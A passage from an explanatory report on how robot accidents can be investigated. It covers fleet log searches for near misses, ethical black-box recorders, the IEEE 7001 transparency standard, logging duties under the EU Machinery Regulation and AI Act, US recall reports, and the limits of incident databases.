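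Once the engineer suspects a pattern, such as a tilt reading that stays constant while the robot's other sensors register movement, a program can search every robot's logs for it. Runs that ended well are as useful as the accident because they can reveal near misses. Suppose the fleet of 1,000 robots did 1.5 million tasks in a month, and the tilt reading froze in 300 of them but only one robot fell. The fault then occurs about once in 5,000 tasks, and something usually prevents the fall. If the reading froze only in the task where the robot fell, the fault is rare but may be very dangerous.

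Near misses also help to test the repair. A policy retrained after an accident may handle that one example and little else, so the team could also start simulations from the other 299 cases. This requires the robots to keep logs of ordinary runs, which companies may be tempted to delete first.

### A flight recorder for robots

Aircraft have carried flight data recorders for decades. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed an equivalent device for robots and autonomous systems that would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that without it, investigators could not discover how and why a robot caused an accident, nobody could be held accountable, and the public would be unlikely to trust robots. Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box" That Explains Their Decision-Making* quotes Winfield telling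 The Guardian that without an internal log it would be "more or less impossible to tell what happened", a problem GMO's team encountered nine years later.

Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes recorders that the project had built and tested on two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) then drafted an open standard for a device or software module that securely records sensor data, motor data and control decisions. The prototypes suggest that such a recorder is practical, but a humanoid with cameras and 29 joints produces far more data than an e-puck.

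An engineer with the recorded inputs and a copy of the network can recompute every number that led to a learned policy's command. An aircraft's recorder doesn't make it possible to rerun a pilot's thoughts in this way. The swaps are still needed because recomputing the numbers doesn't explain the command.

The standard IEEE 7001-2021, from the international engineers' association IEEE, covers transparency more broadly. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presented the draft and its five groups of people who need to understand an autonomous system: users, bystanders and the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard sets five levels of transparency for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. Investigators need to be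 able to trace the internal process that may have led to an accident. The standard is voluntary, but its levels are testable, so a buyer can require a particular level in a contract.

No robot standard from 2025 or 2026 appears to specify what a learned controller must log. CECIMO complained in its *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (January 2026) that standards for the European Union's new rules on software changes and tracing logs were not expected until late 2026.

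### What the law requires

Those rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It contains three duties to keep records:

| What the machine must record | Which machines | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All machinery covered | Five years after the upload |
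| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | Machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" designed for varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |
| Evidence of changes to the software or its configuration, legitimate or not | All machinery covered | No period given |

The duty to record decisions is the most relevant to learned robots, but it covers only software that performs a safety function, and the regulation defines risk in terms of injury and damage to health. The duty clearly applies to software that stops an arm when a person comes near. It probably doesn't apply to a walking policy that wears out the robot's knee, although one could argue that keeping a heavy humanoid upright protects the people around it. If GMO's race had taken place in the EU under these rules, the missing log might not have been a violation, because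 following a lane isn't obviously a safety function.

It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a policy that stopped learning before it left the factory, as most do. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the regulation concerns what a system is capable of and not only when it learns, but this is not an official interpretation.

Both logs that must be kept for a fixed period exist only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The provisions don't give the owner of a wrecked robot a right to see them. The regulation also excludes ordinary motor vehicles (including driverless cars), military and police machines, and machinery built for temporary research use in laboratories. Companies may show non-compliant machines at trade fairs if a sign says that the machines don't comply and the companies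 protect visitors. A humanoid that collapsed at a European trade fair might therefore have no log.

A machine whose AI performed a safety function was originally due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the amendment makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for such machines. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

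These should bring broader logging duties. The AI Act's article on logging, which Better Regulation reproduces, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system in operation. The Commission has yet to adopt the texts that will determine how much of this applies to robots. The amendment, printed in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, does not change the existing logging duties or their starting date, although CECIMO and other industry bodies had asked to postpone the rules on software changes and tracing logs. From January 2027 to August 2028, manufacturers therefore have only the short provisions in the table to go by.

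In the United States, Part 573 of the federal vehicle-safety rules requires a company that recalls vehicles to describe the defect in a report, which the regulator, NHTSA, publishes. This is why outsiders know the four conditions behind Waymo's collision with the pole. Waymo submitted its report 20 days after the accident and included a chronology of its internal reviews. Nothing comparable appears to be public about the Gumi delivery robot.

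The pole report describes the defect, but the form's separate field for the cause contains only "NR", for "not reported".

### Incident databases

Where no law requires a report, outsiders mostly have to rely on incident databases compiled from the news, from which they can establish little. For example, the OECD entry on the August 2026 malfunctions in Beijing combines events from the preparations for the World Humanoid Robot Games and from the World Robot Conference, and gives "technical failures" as the only cause.

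The entry attributes the failure to the "AI system", but it uses that term for the whole robot, so a snapped ankle would also count as an AI failure. It lists object recognition and planning among the system's tasks but doesn't show that either went wrong. The OECD warns that information in the database doesn't represent its official views.

Such entries also can't be used to calculate how often robots damage themselves. This one doesn't give the number of robots involved or make clear whether the robots that lost control were the same ones that hit barriers. News coverage favours failures that look dramatic on video, so a robot that strips a gear in a warehouse is unlikely to be reported. Nobody counts the hours that robots work without incident.

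The database is still useful for finding cases to investigate. Entries would be much more useful if each one covered a single event, named whoever examined the logs, and marked the cause as established, suspected or unknown. The public evidence doesn't establish the cause of any of the Beijing malfunctions in this entry.
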